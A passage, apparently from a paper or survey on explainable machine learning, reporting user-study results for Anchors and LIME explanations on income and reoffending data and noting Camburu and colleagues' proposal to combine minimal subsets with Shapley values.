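The Anchors study offers indirect evidence, because participants saw a second explanation after the first. With a second anchor, they answered 62% of cases in the income data instead of 43%, but their precision (the share of their answers that were right) fell from 100% to 87%. In the reoffending data, they answered 45% instead of 25%, and precision fell only from 98% to 96%. The share of all cases they predicted correctly rose from about 43% to 54% on the income data and from about 24% to 43% on the reoffending data. A second LIME explanation helped on the income data but not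 on the reoffending data, where precision fell from 98% to 73%.

Some of these changes may come from practice, since the second explanation always followed the first. Each explanation in the study also covered a different decision, so readers never had to reconcile two subsets for a single applicant. Camburu and colleagues suggested showing minimal subsets and Shapley values side by side, but left it to future user studies to test whether people benefit from either kind or from the combination.
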